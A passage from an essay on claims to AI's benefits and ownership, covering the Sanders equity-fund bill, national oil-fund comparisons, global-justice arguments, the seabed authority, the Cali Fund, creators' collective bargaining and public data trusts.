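That would make the American government a trustee, holding property for other people until it can deliver it to them. A trustee who could find only one of eleven heirs might pay that heir's share at once, but wouldn't give him the other ten. A bill on this model would set money aside for people abroad. Even a tenth of the payout would come to $35 billion a year, which Congress could distribute through existing aid programmes. The Sanders bill sets nothing aside, and once 340 million people were used to receiving the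 whole payment, their representatives would find it hard to reduce.

### Oil in Alaska and Norway

Sanders compares his fund to those of Alaska and Norway. Alaska created its fund from oil revenue 50 years ago, and it now holds over $89 billion. Norway set up its fund in 1990, and Zuckerman values it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian citizen. The Sanders fund would be about three times as large as Norway's but would come to only about $20,600 per American.

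Both governments started with something they already owned or controlled. Leddy's article *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that DeHaven considers this the main difference from the Sanders plan. Alaska sold its oil and invested part of the proceeds, whereas the Sanders fund would begin by taking shares that belong to someone else.

Oil also has a location, which determines which government may sell it. This works even when a deposit crosses a border. The Frigg gas field lies partly in Norwegian and partly in British waters, and in 1976 the two countries agreed to divide it according to how much gas was on each side, which gave Norway about 61 per cent. Neither country claimed the whole field on the grounds that its company had built the platform. If we treated training data like the Frigg field, each country would get a share in proportion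 to what its people had supplied, regardless of where the AI company was based.

Another difference is that oil runs out. When Norway sells a barrel, later Norwegians can't sell it again, so the government saves the money for them in the fund. But a novel can still be used after a thousand models have been trained on it. Americans in 2050 could tax the AI companies of 2050, so they don't need today's Americans to save for them. Sanders might reply that the companies will be too powerful to tax by then. If that is true, the companies' power is a good reason to act soon, but it is a different reason from the depletion that justifies Norway's saving.

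Norway also spread its risk by selling oil and buying shares in thousands of companies around the world, so its citizens no longer depend on one commodity. The Sanders fund would keep its money in a single industry during what may be the largest technology investment boom in history. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier booms, including those in canals, railways and internet companies, often ended in falling prices. OpenAI's proposed fund looks more like Norway's because it would also invest in other industries.

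Norway's own fund is one of the largest foreign owners of American technology shares, so the Sanders tax would transfer part of the Norwegian public's savings to the American public.

### Seven commissioners

A fund this large would attract people who want to use it for their own ends, so the bill restricts its commissioners. No more than four of the seven may belong to one party, none may own AI shares or have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and none may take a job with one for five years after leaving. They must publish their votes at least every quarter and may not use the fund's votes to coordinate competing companies.

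But the president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held all three offices, it could probably find two or three sympathetic people outside the party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Federal law protected members of the Federal Trade Commission in the same words, but Trump fired two of them in March 2025.

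Congress would also control the payments and could raise them before an election. Alaska's legislature decides its state's dividend each year. According to the bill's figures, that dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, rose to $1,702, and then dropped to $1,000. A fixed formula would be safer, but it would leave Congress less free to respond if AI put many people out of work.

### Sixty dollars in every hundred

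A government that owned half of the AI industry would gain whenever the industry did. If a new safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103. Voters might oppose the law for that reason, even if it would prevent a disaster. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and may prosecute them, so it couldn't be neutral if it owned part of them.

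The government already has an interest in the companies' profits, because it can take $21 in federal corporate tax from every $100 a company earns. If it also owned half the shares, it would get half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50, nearly three times as much. A 5 per cent stake would raise the total only to about $25, so OpenAI's offer would create a much smaller conflict.

Critics have other worries about that offer. Zuckerman suspects that a fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition, and a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that Altman may be seeking the government's goodwill or its contracts. Even a small stake could help OpenAI in these ways, because an official who had just announced that every American was a partner in the company might be reluctant to block its next model.

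Sanders can reply that his commissioners would have a duty to protect public safety, so they could vote for a safer product even if it reduced profit. This is an advantage over an ordinary shareholding. But Congress, not the commission, writes the laws, and its members would hear from voters concerned about their cheques.

### A start-up in Toronto

Columbia Gorge News reports that some critics expect AI companies to leave the country. Under the bill, an American AI company that moved its headquarters abroad through a merger would still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new company. It would also count as American if its managers stayed mostly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. The bill exempts companies that already do substantial business in the new country. Data centres are also hard to move, so most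 existing companies would probably stay.

New companies are a bigger problem. Someone who starts a company in Toronto hasn't relocated it, so these rules wouldn't apply, and Congress could hardly force a Canadian company to issue shares. A founder who stayed in California would face a strange threshold. Her company would owe nothing with $199 million in AI receipts, but if it was worth $4 billion, another $2 million in receipts would cost its owners about $2 billion.

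Investors would take this into account from the start. They would bear all the losses of start-ups that failed but keep only half of each one that succeeded. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that the bill would slow innovation, and this effect on investors is probably the best reason to believe it. A tax that rose gradually with a company's size would do less damage.

### The same money through taxes

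Congress could tax AI companies' profits instead of taking shares in the companies. If they paid out all their profits, raising the tax rate on those profits from 21 to 60.5 per cent would bring in as much as owning half the shares. The tax wouldn't require a commission or forced separations, and a later Congress could adjust the rate. The Congressional Research Service lists tax reform among the ways to share the gains from AI.

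Shares have one advantage over taxes as a source of government income. A company can lower its tax bill by reporting its profits in Ireland, but it can't pay its founder a dividend without paying the government the same amount per share. This would matter a great deal if AI profits became very large and easy to move between countries.

Taxes have an advantage if most of the profits from AI don't go to its developers. Competition may force developers to sell their models cheaply, so that most of the gains go to the banks, hospitals and shops that use them. Half of OpenAI might then be worth very little, while a general tax on profits would still raise money. OpenAI's more diversified fund would also do better than Sanders's in this case.

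Public ownership would give the government votes in a company, which a tax can't. With half the seats on the board, the government's representatives could delay the release of a model that worried them, even if no law forbade it. For people who want public ownership mainly for this reason, the $1,000 is a minor benefit. They argue that those who have to live with AI should have a say in it, but the bill gives no say to people outside the United States, who also have to live with it.

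## Humanity as claimant

The simplest way to include people abroad is to make all of humanity the claimant. Then nobody has to choose between nations or check who wrote the training data. But "AI belongs to everyone" could mean that everyone should benefit from AI, that everyone owns it, or that everyone should help run it. Most arguments on behalf of humanity support only the claim that everyone should benefit.

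### Forceps and seat belts

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument under surgical drapes and kept it secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free.

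Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, think that Volvo did what inventors of important technologies owe the world. Their "Central Claim" is that advanced technologies "belong to the world", meaning that everyone, including people who contributed nothing directly, is entitled to benefit materially from them. People must actually benefit, so a free chatbot does nothing to satisfy the claim of a woman without electricity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count a technology as advanced if it could transform many parts of life and do enormous good, as they expect AI to do.

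The claim is weaker than "belong to the world" suggests. It doesn't include a right to decide how the technology is governed. Free products, affordable prices, public services or cash could all satisfy it, and inventors may still receive more than other people. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh reject only an inventor's claim to *exclusive* benefit. Volvo could therefore meet the standard while owning its patent and factories and keeping its profits.

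### Four arguments that don't depend on who made AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, and four of them would apply even if a company had invented AI without anyone's help.

One argument is based on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If a technology is the best practicable way to provide health care or education, people who lack these have a claim to that technology. Governments have the first duty to provide it, and if they fail, the duty passes to whoever can help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this claim ends once people's basic needs are met, and that most uses of AI aren't yet necessary for meeting those needs.

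Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue from beneficence, the duty to do good. If we can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to ourselves, we should. Frontier models cost a great deal to build, but they would judge the cost of sharing relative to the good it does. This standard can be very demanding. It would require a teacher to give away most of her salary if that would prevent ten deaths, and few people think she must. They acknowledge that some philosophers count the absolute cost instead.

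Another argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country. Neither child did anything to deserve this, and access to technology could narrow the gap or widen it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need only a duty to make the world less unfair, so they don't have to identify an owner, unlike Rawls's critics, who ask who owns undeserved talents.

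The fourth argument concerns the world economy. Trade rules and sanctions affect people who never agreed to them and can't escape them, so the rules should be fair to everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the rules are unfair, and that those who profit from an unjust system should help repair it. AI companies, with their global supply chains, profit greatly from it.

All four arguments would apply equally to an oil company or a bank with the same profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology is an unusually powerful way to raise living standards, and that AI companies have to act because governments aren't doing their part. This may show that AI companies have large duties, but someone can be owed help without owning any of the helper's resources, as when a strong swimmer ought to rescue a drowning child.

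### A fisherman on a remote island

The fifth argument is about how people made AI, so it comes closest to a claim of ownership. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call it the "global tree of knowledge", and it has two versions.

In the historical version, science is a practice that people have sustained for centuries for the common good, and anyone who takes from it should put something back. AI developers rely on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, for example. Nozick argued that we don't owe anything for benefits that others simply provide. If your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, you don't owe them a day's work just because you enjoyed listening from your window. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike the listener, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

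The other version is about people alive today. AI depends on miners, teachers, power-station workers and taxpayers all over the world, and everyone who contributes should get something back. Companies have paid some of these people, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that they have paid all of them fairly.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then consider the objection that many people contributed nothing. A fisherman on a remote island may never have written a word online, paid a tax that funded research or mined any metal for a chip. They reply that he may own a share of the natural resources that went into the technology, if Paine was right that the earth is common property. They also argue that nobody can separate all the contributions or identify everyone in the huge number of people who made them, so the best practical way to pay contributors is to pay everyone. For children, who have had no time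 to contribute, they suggest relying on the historical version.

The second reply is a good reason to pay the fisherman. If the $350 billion a year expected from the Sanders fund were divided among all 8.3 billion people in the world, each would get about $42 a year. If one person in ten had contributed nothing, excluding them would raise everyone else's payment to about $47. It would be foolish to investigate billions of people's lives to pay each contributor five dollars more.

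But this doesn't show that the fisherman is owed the money. A bus company might let a few people ride without tickets because inspectors cost more than the lost fares, and those passengers still haven't paid. If somebody found a cheap way to identify contributors, the fisherman would lose his claim. The reply doesn't support equal shares either. We can't measure each person's contribution, but we can be confident that Americans supplied more training text than Papua New Guineans did. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much each person should get.

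The fisherman would do better to rely on the arguments from need and luck, which don't depend on what he contributed. But if he becomes rich, those arguments will no longer support paying him.

### What the Pope means by goods for everyone

Under Catholic teaching, the fisherman has a claim regardless of what he has done or what he needs. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) about AI, Pope Leo XIV restates the principle of the "universal destination of goods", which holds that God gave the earth to the whole human family, so every person has a right to use its goods. Leo extends the principle from soil, water and air to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data.

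Leo XIV accepts a right to private property, but holds that it is "always subordinate" to the purpose of serving everyone. The Church values property as a way to protect and manage goods so that they serve the common good. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that a starving man who takes a loaf he needs to survive isn't a thief, even though the baker rightfully owned it. Similarly, an AI company could own its model and sell access, but it might be wrong to keep the model from a hospital that couldn't pay. Leo XIV objects to concentrated ownership "without adequate forms of sharing and access", but doesn't say how much sharing would be adequate.

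The principle is harder to apply to algorithms than to water, because people made the algorithms. A believer can reply that human intelligence is also a gift from God, but so is the intelligence behind every novel and bakery. The principle then limits all property, and AI is a very important case. Someone who doesn't believe in God would need a different reason to think the goods were meant for everyone.

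Later in the encyclical, Leo gives a second reason for sharing data. "Data is the product of many contributors", he writes, and we shouldn't sell it off or entrust it to a select few. He asks people to think creatively about managing it as a common or shared good. Unlike the first reason, this one depends on who contributed. The many contributors may not include everyone, so a person could accept this reason and still exclude the fisherman.

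Leo also doesn't want a single world body to run everything. By the principle of subsidiarity, a higher authority shouldn't take over what families, associations or local communities can do for themselves, and the people making decisions should be as close as possible to those affected. He adds that in digital life the highest authority is often a technology company, not a state. Villagers might therefore manage recordings of their own language, while governments ensured that companies treated the villagers fairly. The whole world could benefit from the recordings without managing them.

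The two principles can conflict. If the villagers sold their recordings exclusively to one company, local control would reduce access for everyone else. Leo answers that subsidiarity needs solidarity, a concern for people outside the group, because otherwise it only protects particular interests.

In *Pope Leo*, Gardels takes the encyclical to support "universal basic capital", under which everyone would own some income-producing assets. But the passages he quotes call for growth that includes the poor from the start, fairer taxes and social protection. Giving everyone shares is only one way a government could pursue these aims.

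### Oil under someone else's country

Charles Beitz offered an argument for global sharing that does not rely on God or on people having contributed to what is shared. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he imagined representatives of all the world's societies choosing principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing what natural resources their own societies had. Beitz thought they would agree to share the benefits of those resources so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

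He considered this case for sharing stronger than the case for sharing talents. A surgeon's skill is part of who she is, and she develops it as she lives her life, so she may have a special claim to it even if she doesn't deserve it. Oil isn't part of anyone and lies in the ground until somebody takes it. Whoever takes it leaves less for others and owes them a justification. Sharing oil also avoids Nozick's complaint that sharing talents treats people as a means.

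Beitz thought this would be true even if societies had nothing to do with one another. Since they do trade and invest across borders, he also argued that the difference principle should apply to the whole world.

Rawls disagreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions and on how hard its people work. Japan became rich with few natural resources, while Argentina had plenty and struggled. Rawls also imagined two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. He thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second, which a global difference principle might require for as long as the gap lasted. He accepted only a duty to help "burdened societies" until they could run decent institutions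 of their own.

Rawls's example doesn't show why a child born in the pastoral country should be poorer because of a choice her grandparents made. Japan's success doesn't refute Beitz's argument about resources either, just as the fact that some people become rich without an inheritance doesn't settle who should inherit. Rawls is more convincing about what makes aid useful, since a government that can't keep its clinics open may gain little from a share of an oil field or a data centre.

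Beitz's argument about resources works for things that nobody made, that aren't part of a person, and that run short when someone takes them. The assets behind AI meet these conditions only in part:

| Asset | Did people make it? | Is it part of a person? | Does taking it leave less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | No | No | Yes |
| Chip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Folk tales and old books | Yes, but the makers are dead | No | No |
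| Private messages and voice recordings | Yes | Closely tied to one | No |
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |

Beitz distinguishes natural resources, such as oil, from people's talents. Compute is more like oil because it is external to people and scarce, but unlike oil, it has makers and buyers. We could apply his argument to the raw materials alone, but the blank silicon in a $30,000 chip costs only a few dollars. Personal data is closer to talents. Folk tales and old books resemble natural resources because they have no living maker, but a company that copies them doesn't deprive anyone else of them.

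Beitz's argument from cooperation suits AI better. A Californian company designs a chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it with Dutch machines, and people on every continent use the resulting model. But the argument supports sharing the gains of the whole world economy, not just those from AI.

### Mining the ocean floor

Humanity already owns something in law, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) vests all rights to the minerals of the deep seabed in mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed in 1967 that the deep seabed should belong to no nation, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared it the "common heritage of mankind". The convention made this declaration binding on the countries that joined.

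The Authority makes the rules for mining, grants contracts, inspects the work and collects royalties, which it must share fairly with particular regard for developing countries. A company that wants to mine metal-rich nodules has to find a country to sponsor it. It may then have to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority gives the company one half and reserves the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has little reason to put all the best nodules in one half.

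Rich countries disliked the original terms. The convention obliged mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries when it wasn't available on the open market. It also capped production to protect mines on land, and required member states to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. A 1994 agreement dropped all three provisions, required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures on commercial terms, and let groups of states, including the largest consumers of the minerals, block decisions of the Authority's council. Most rich countries then joined, but the United States never did.

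By the end of 2025, no company had begun commercial mining under the Authority, so there were no royalties to share. The Authority's members also hadn't finished the mining rules. The Authority had signed about thirty exploration contracts, and the contractors had trained several hundred people from developing countries. In practice, humanity's ownership had produced some training, scientific data and a set of reserved sites.

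Royalties may eventually come, but each person's share would be small. If a mine sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 5 per cent royalty, the $100 million would be just over one cent per person worldwide.

The Authority's legal title also has limits. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law, without the Authority's approval. Establishing such a title over AI would be even harder, because companies already own the chips and the models, whereas nobody was mining the deep seabed when the General Assembly made its declaration.

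### Seven thousand dollars for nature

Genetic data is a closer parallel to training data than seabed minerals are. Once a scientist puts a frog's DNA sequence in an online database, a drug company can copy it without visiting the country where the frog lives. A country that charges for access to its plants and animals gets nothing from the download. At a UN biodiversity conference in Colombia in 2024, governments agreed to create the Cali Fund to try to close this loophole.

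Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) explains that large companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, agribusiness and technology "should" contribute 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue to the fund. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit would pay $100 million at the first rate or $50 million at the second. Nobody has to trace a drug back to a particular organism, so the fund avoids the problem that makes it so hard to pay individual writers for training data.

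At least half of the Cali Fund's money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, in recognition of their role as "custodians of biodiversity", according to CETAF's *Private Sector Joins Global Effort as CBD Launches Cali Fund*. The rest is for conservation and helping countries use genetic data themselves.

But the payments are voluntary. The first, $1,000 from the British start-up TierraViva AI, arrived in November 2025, nine months after the fund opened. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that three companies had paid a total of $7,085 by October 2026. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a single company with sales of about $7 million should pay that much.

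Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* that an international association of drug companies also called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. When governments met in Armenia in October 2026, they still had to settle whether a company should pay on all its revenue or only on revenue from products that use genetic data, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. If only a tenth of the drug company's sales came from such products, its bill would fall from $50 million to $5 million. AI companies could similarly dispute which of their products depend on public data.

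The Cali Fund also isn't based on common ownership by humanity. In 1983 governments described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind, but the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's rights over its own. The convention's draft decision in Armenia, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirms "the sovereign rights of States over their natural resources". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Nagoya Protocol, a related agreement, as roughly a deal in which users pay for genetic resources. The paper contrasts such deals with the argument that everyone should share in AI's benefits because everyone bears some of its risks. A Cali Fund for AI would most naturally pay the people who supply and look after data, so the fisherman might get nothing.

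### Sharing chips, models or money

Even if everyone has a claim to benefit from AI, someone has to decide what to give them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three forms of benefit: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

The resources include chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Several countries could create a shared pool of compute, or a government could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. This would help those countries build models for their own languages and depend less on foreign companies. But each resource is of limited use without the others, and engineers may leave the country that trained them. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Chips sent abroad are also unavailable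 to the leading developers, and could help someone build a dangerous system.

Sharing access is easier because a country can use a model without being able to build one. Companies could publish their models' weights or charge less in poor countries. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Regional prices are common for other digital services, although customers in rich countries can disguise their location to pay less. A model that anyone can use may also help people who want to attack computer systems or build weapons.

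Money is the most flexible option, since people who need medicine more than AI can buy medicine. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs little while profits are low. A group of governments could instead buy shares in AI companies and send the dividends abroad. These payments would tend to rise as AI became more valuable and more disruptive. Shareholders or voters may resist either plan. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid.

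Dennis and colleagues also warn that benefit sharing might be unnecessary if AI spreads quickly through ordinary markets, and note that capable free models are already available in most countries. They add that governments may share AI to win allies or customers. This can still help the recipients, but a government that shares AI for diplomatic reasons can stop when its diplomacy changes.

### A right without a court

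Unlike a nation, humanity has no treasury or courts. The Seabed Authority shows that governments can create a trustee for mankind, but also that a country can refuse to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds under the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. These institutions could distribute money soon, but they can't make an American company contribute.

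Control over chips could help enforce humanity's claim. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor AI safety and promote access and benefit sharing. Only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but it would make a universal right depend on their compliance. A farmer with as good a claim as anyone else could lose his share because his government refused inspections.

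A right can exist without anyone to enforce it. A prisoner in a dictatorship has a right not to be tortured, even if no court will help her. Likewise, it can be true that everyone should benefit from AI, even if no one can enforce that claim. But saying that humanity holds the property rights in AI is much less useful if no one can collect the income or exclude anyone on its behalf.

Even if somebody could collect the money, each person might get very little. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake would create a fund worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year to everyone in the world, each person would receive about 26 cents. The much larger Sanders fund would pay each person $42.

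These sums look small partly because everyone gets the same amount. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If only those 830 million people shared the $350 billion, each would get about $420, or at least 140 days' income. But this would leave out nine-tenths of the supposed owners. The arguments from human rights and unfair luck can justify this, but people who think everyone inherited AI equally would have to explain why most heirs get nothing.

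Governments might also keep the money. A dictator who receives his citizens' share of a global fund can spend it on his army, much as he could with oil revenue. The fund could instead send cash directly to people's phones, but Dennis and colleagues point out that people may object to outsiders deciding who gets money within a country, especially if the sums are large.

A country that relies on donated access to AI could also lose that access, as it could lose any foreign supplier. But a donor can't take back cash that people have already spent or published weights that they have already downloaded. This is a good reason to prefer those forms of sharing where they are safe.

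### Why access may be worth more than cash

One possible reply to the complaint about small payments comes from Volvo's seat belt, whose design the company shared for free. If Volvo had charged other companies one dollar a car on ten million cars a year, and divided the money among the three billion people then alive, each person would have received a third of a cent a year. The free design was worth far more than that to anyone whose life it saved. Since Volvo could share the design without using it up, dividing royalties would have been a poor way to share the benefit.

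A company could share the weights of a medical model in the same way, although each clinic would still need computing power to run it. If the model helps a nurse recognise meningitis in time, it is worth much more to her patient than 26 cents or even $42.

An open AI system is useful only to people who can access it. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. A study they cite found that 47 per cent of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with 12 per cent of people in the countryside. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between an open licence and a system that people can actually use. Governments and UN agencies have promoted open AI for development, but no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the main international standard for digital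 public goods.

These people need capacity before access, and capacity costs money. One person can't build a mobile phone mast with $42 a year, but a district of 100,000 people would receive $4.2 million a year, which could connect its clinics and pay technicians to maintain the equipment. The payments are worth much more if people pool them. They would then have to agree on how to spend the money, and a district council may understand its clinics better than a ministry or a UN fund does. However, the council would be acting for the people of the district, not for humanity.

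## Contributors, peoples and alliances as claimants

Groups other than nations and humanity as a whole could claim part of AI, such as a writers' association, a Māori tribe or an alliance of ten governments. Unlike humanity, these groups can sign contracts and go to court. They differ a lot in who belongs and who may speak for them. For example, nobody can apply to be Māori the way any writer can apply to join a writers' association.

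### Dairy farmers and songwriters

American antitrust law generally forbids competing sellers from fixing prices, and it treats a novelist who owns her copyrights as a business rather than an employee who can join a union. Two novelists who agree on a price to charge OpenAI may therefore be breaking the law. RadicalxChange thinks this protects the wrong side when a few large buyers face millions of small sellers. It wants a "safe harbor" that would let groups of rights holders negotiate jointly with the big AI developers and go to binding arbitration if the talks fail.

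Farmers have had a similar exemption for a century. The U.S. *Capper-Volstead Act* (1922) lets farmers, ranchers, dairymen and fruit growers process and sell their products together. Their association must work for its members' mutual benefit and may not handle more produce from outsiders than from members. It must also either give each member only one vote, regardless of how much stock they own, or limit dividends to 8 per cent a year. If it raises prices unduly, the Secretary of Agriculture can order it to stop.

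The voting rule could matter greatly to writers. Suppose a publisher with 40,000 books forms an association with 500 authors who have ten books each. The publisher would have 89 per cent of the votes if they were allotted by number of books, but only one vote in 501 if each member had one. The farm law doesn't require one vote per member, since an association can choose to limit dividends instead and let its largest member control it.

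Capper-Volstead also defines members by what they produce, whereas current AI proposals define them by what they own. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress consider letting "rights holders" bargain together. A reporter whose newspaper owns her articles isn't a rights holder, so the newspaper would bargain, and she would get money only if the newspaper shared it.

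The *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, a bill that four members of the U.S. House introduced in June, would let songwriters and performers who own their copyrights negotiate jointly with AI developers or jointly refuse to license their music. The bill is meant to favour small copyright owners. They would qualify if they had earned less than $1 million from licensing in the previous year or counted as a small business. These conditions exclude the big record companies, which can negotiate on their own, but also a session drummer who owns no copyright. Another condition, possibly a drafting mistake, limits the negotiations to musicians and large online music platforms, which would exclude most of the AI developers the bill is supposed to cover.

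### Milk that the dairy already has

Farmers can withhold their milk from a dairy that refuses their price, but novelists may have no such leverage over an AI company, which may already have their novels and be entitled to use them for free. The White House wants Congress to let rights holders bargain, but says the law should not address whether AI companies need a licence, which it believes they don't. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Department of Justice filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI's defence on this point.

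If the courts agree with the government, OpenAI will be free to ignore any price the novelists set. They could still withhold unpublished work or paywalled articles, but not what the company already has. If the courts decide that training requires a licence, the exemption will become very valuable.

RadicalxChange says its proposal doesn't require anyone to settle the dispute over fair use. That is true of the right to negotiate, but probably not of the arbitration. An arbitrator setting a fair price will want to know what each side could do without a deal, which depends heavily on whether the company may legally train on the books anyway.

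Congress may not act soon. RadicalxChange notes that a similar bill for news publishers has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but has never reached a vote of the full Senate. Giella lists several other options for Congress, including compulsory licences, an opt-out system for creators, and leaving everything to the courts.

### Leaving after a month

Some publishers have organised without waiting for Congress. The RSL Collective is a non-profit that aims to negotiate with AI companies on behalf of publishers, including Yahoo, Reddit and USA Today. According to WAN-IFRA (2026), a publisher can join one month and leave the next, and may make its own deals while a member. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency's *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence* describes a similar collective scheme, intended particularly for authors and publishers who can't negotiate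 directly. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers opt in, and that the scheme operates alongside their direct agreements.

Easy exit protects a publisher from a badly run association, but it also weakens the association. Suppose ten publishers have similar archives. An AI company would lose $100 million without any of the archives, but only $40 million if it had one, because they overlap. Together the publishers could demand up to $100 million, or $10 million each. The company might instead offer one of them $20 million to leave. The other nine could then demand at most $40 million, or about $4.4 million each, so every publisher has a reason to be the one who leaves. The company would pay at most $60 million in total, $40 million less than all ten could have demanded together.

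The association could prevent this by requiring members to stay for five years and give up separate deals. But fewer publishers would join, and the association would look more like the cartels that antitrust law prohibits. RSL also has a more basic problem, because Digiday reported that AI companies had yet to comply with its licensing standard.

Data cooperatives may have more bargaining power because they hold data that nobody can scrape. MIDATA in Switzerland and SalusCoop in Spain pool health data, and JoinData in the Netherlands handles farm data. Garrido-Merchán compares such cooperatives to credit unions, which belong to their depositors. A patient who leaves can withdraw her records from the pool, but she can't easily remove them from a model already trained on them, so her right to leave is most useful before the cooperative signs its first contract.

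It also matters whom an association counts as a member. Reddit is a member of the RSL Collective, but the people who wrote its posts are not. Reddit's earlier deals paid them nothing, and a better deal for Reddit would not change that.

### A public trust for the web

Most people will never join an association to sell their forum posts. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a national public trust bargain on their behalf. The trust would scrape the web, clean and document the data, and license it to commercial AI developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. A developer with no sales would owe nothing, while one whose model replaced many illustrators would presumably owe a lot. The money would go into funds for people who sustain the digital commons, such as grants for artists. Canada already does something similar with a levy on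 cassettes and CDs.

A developer could avoid the charge by doing its own web scraping. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, so they suggest a law requiring developers to get the trust's permission before training commercial models on web data. A weaker alternative is a label, like the one on Fair Trade coffee, for companies that use only the trust's data.

The trust would then have to check that they did. It could alter a tiny part of the data so that any model trained on it would give a secret answer to a secret question. A model that didn't give the answer probably wasn't trained on the trust's data. The right answer wouldn't show whether the model had been trained on other data as well, so the developer would also have to hand over copies of the model saved at many points during training. The trust would repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Chan and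 colleagues admit that nobody knows whether a reliable version of the secret questions exists, and that repeating the training would be expensive.

The trust would collect most public web pages without asking their authors, while users of sites that forbid scraping could opt in. For email and social media, the government could either invite people to transfer their data or order the companies to transfer it. Chan and colleagues argue that compulsory transfer only seems radical because we are used to companies holding the data, often without meaningful consent. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but compulsory transfer would also lack consent. Someone who never really agreed to let Google keep her emails may still prefer Google to a body that her government set up.

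They worry that a government might press the trust to release private data for an intelligence agency's model, so they want the trust to be as independent as a central bank and funded partly by its royalties. The trustees would represent a wide range of people and report to the legislature. But they would represent the public of only one country, while the trust would license pages from all over the world. It would include a Peruvian translator's work, for example, but she would have no say in choosing the trustees.

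In 2023 Chan and colleagues knew of no initiative to build a data trust for training data, and the United States now seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In its framework, the White House asks Congress to make federal data sets available to companies and universities in formats ready for AI training, and doesn't mention a royalty. Chan and colleagues also warned that a trust would lose bargaining power as developers learned to generate their own data, and developers have since become much better at this.

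### Ten days of Māori speech

A writers' association exists because its members want something from companies, but Māori tribes existed for centuries before anyone wanted to train a model on their language, so they are a fixed group. People belong by descent, so a woman is still Māori if she moves to London or disagrees with her tribe's leaders.

*Through thick and thin* (Fia and van Maanen, 2025) uses this difference to sort the groups that govern data. Members of a "thin" group, like publishers in a licensing scheme, have mostly contractual ties and can leave without losing much. Members of a "thick" group share much more, perhaps including a language, a history and ideas about how to live, so they lose more by leaving and it matters more that the group governs itself well.

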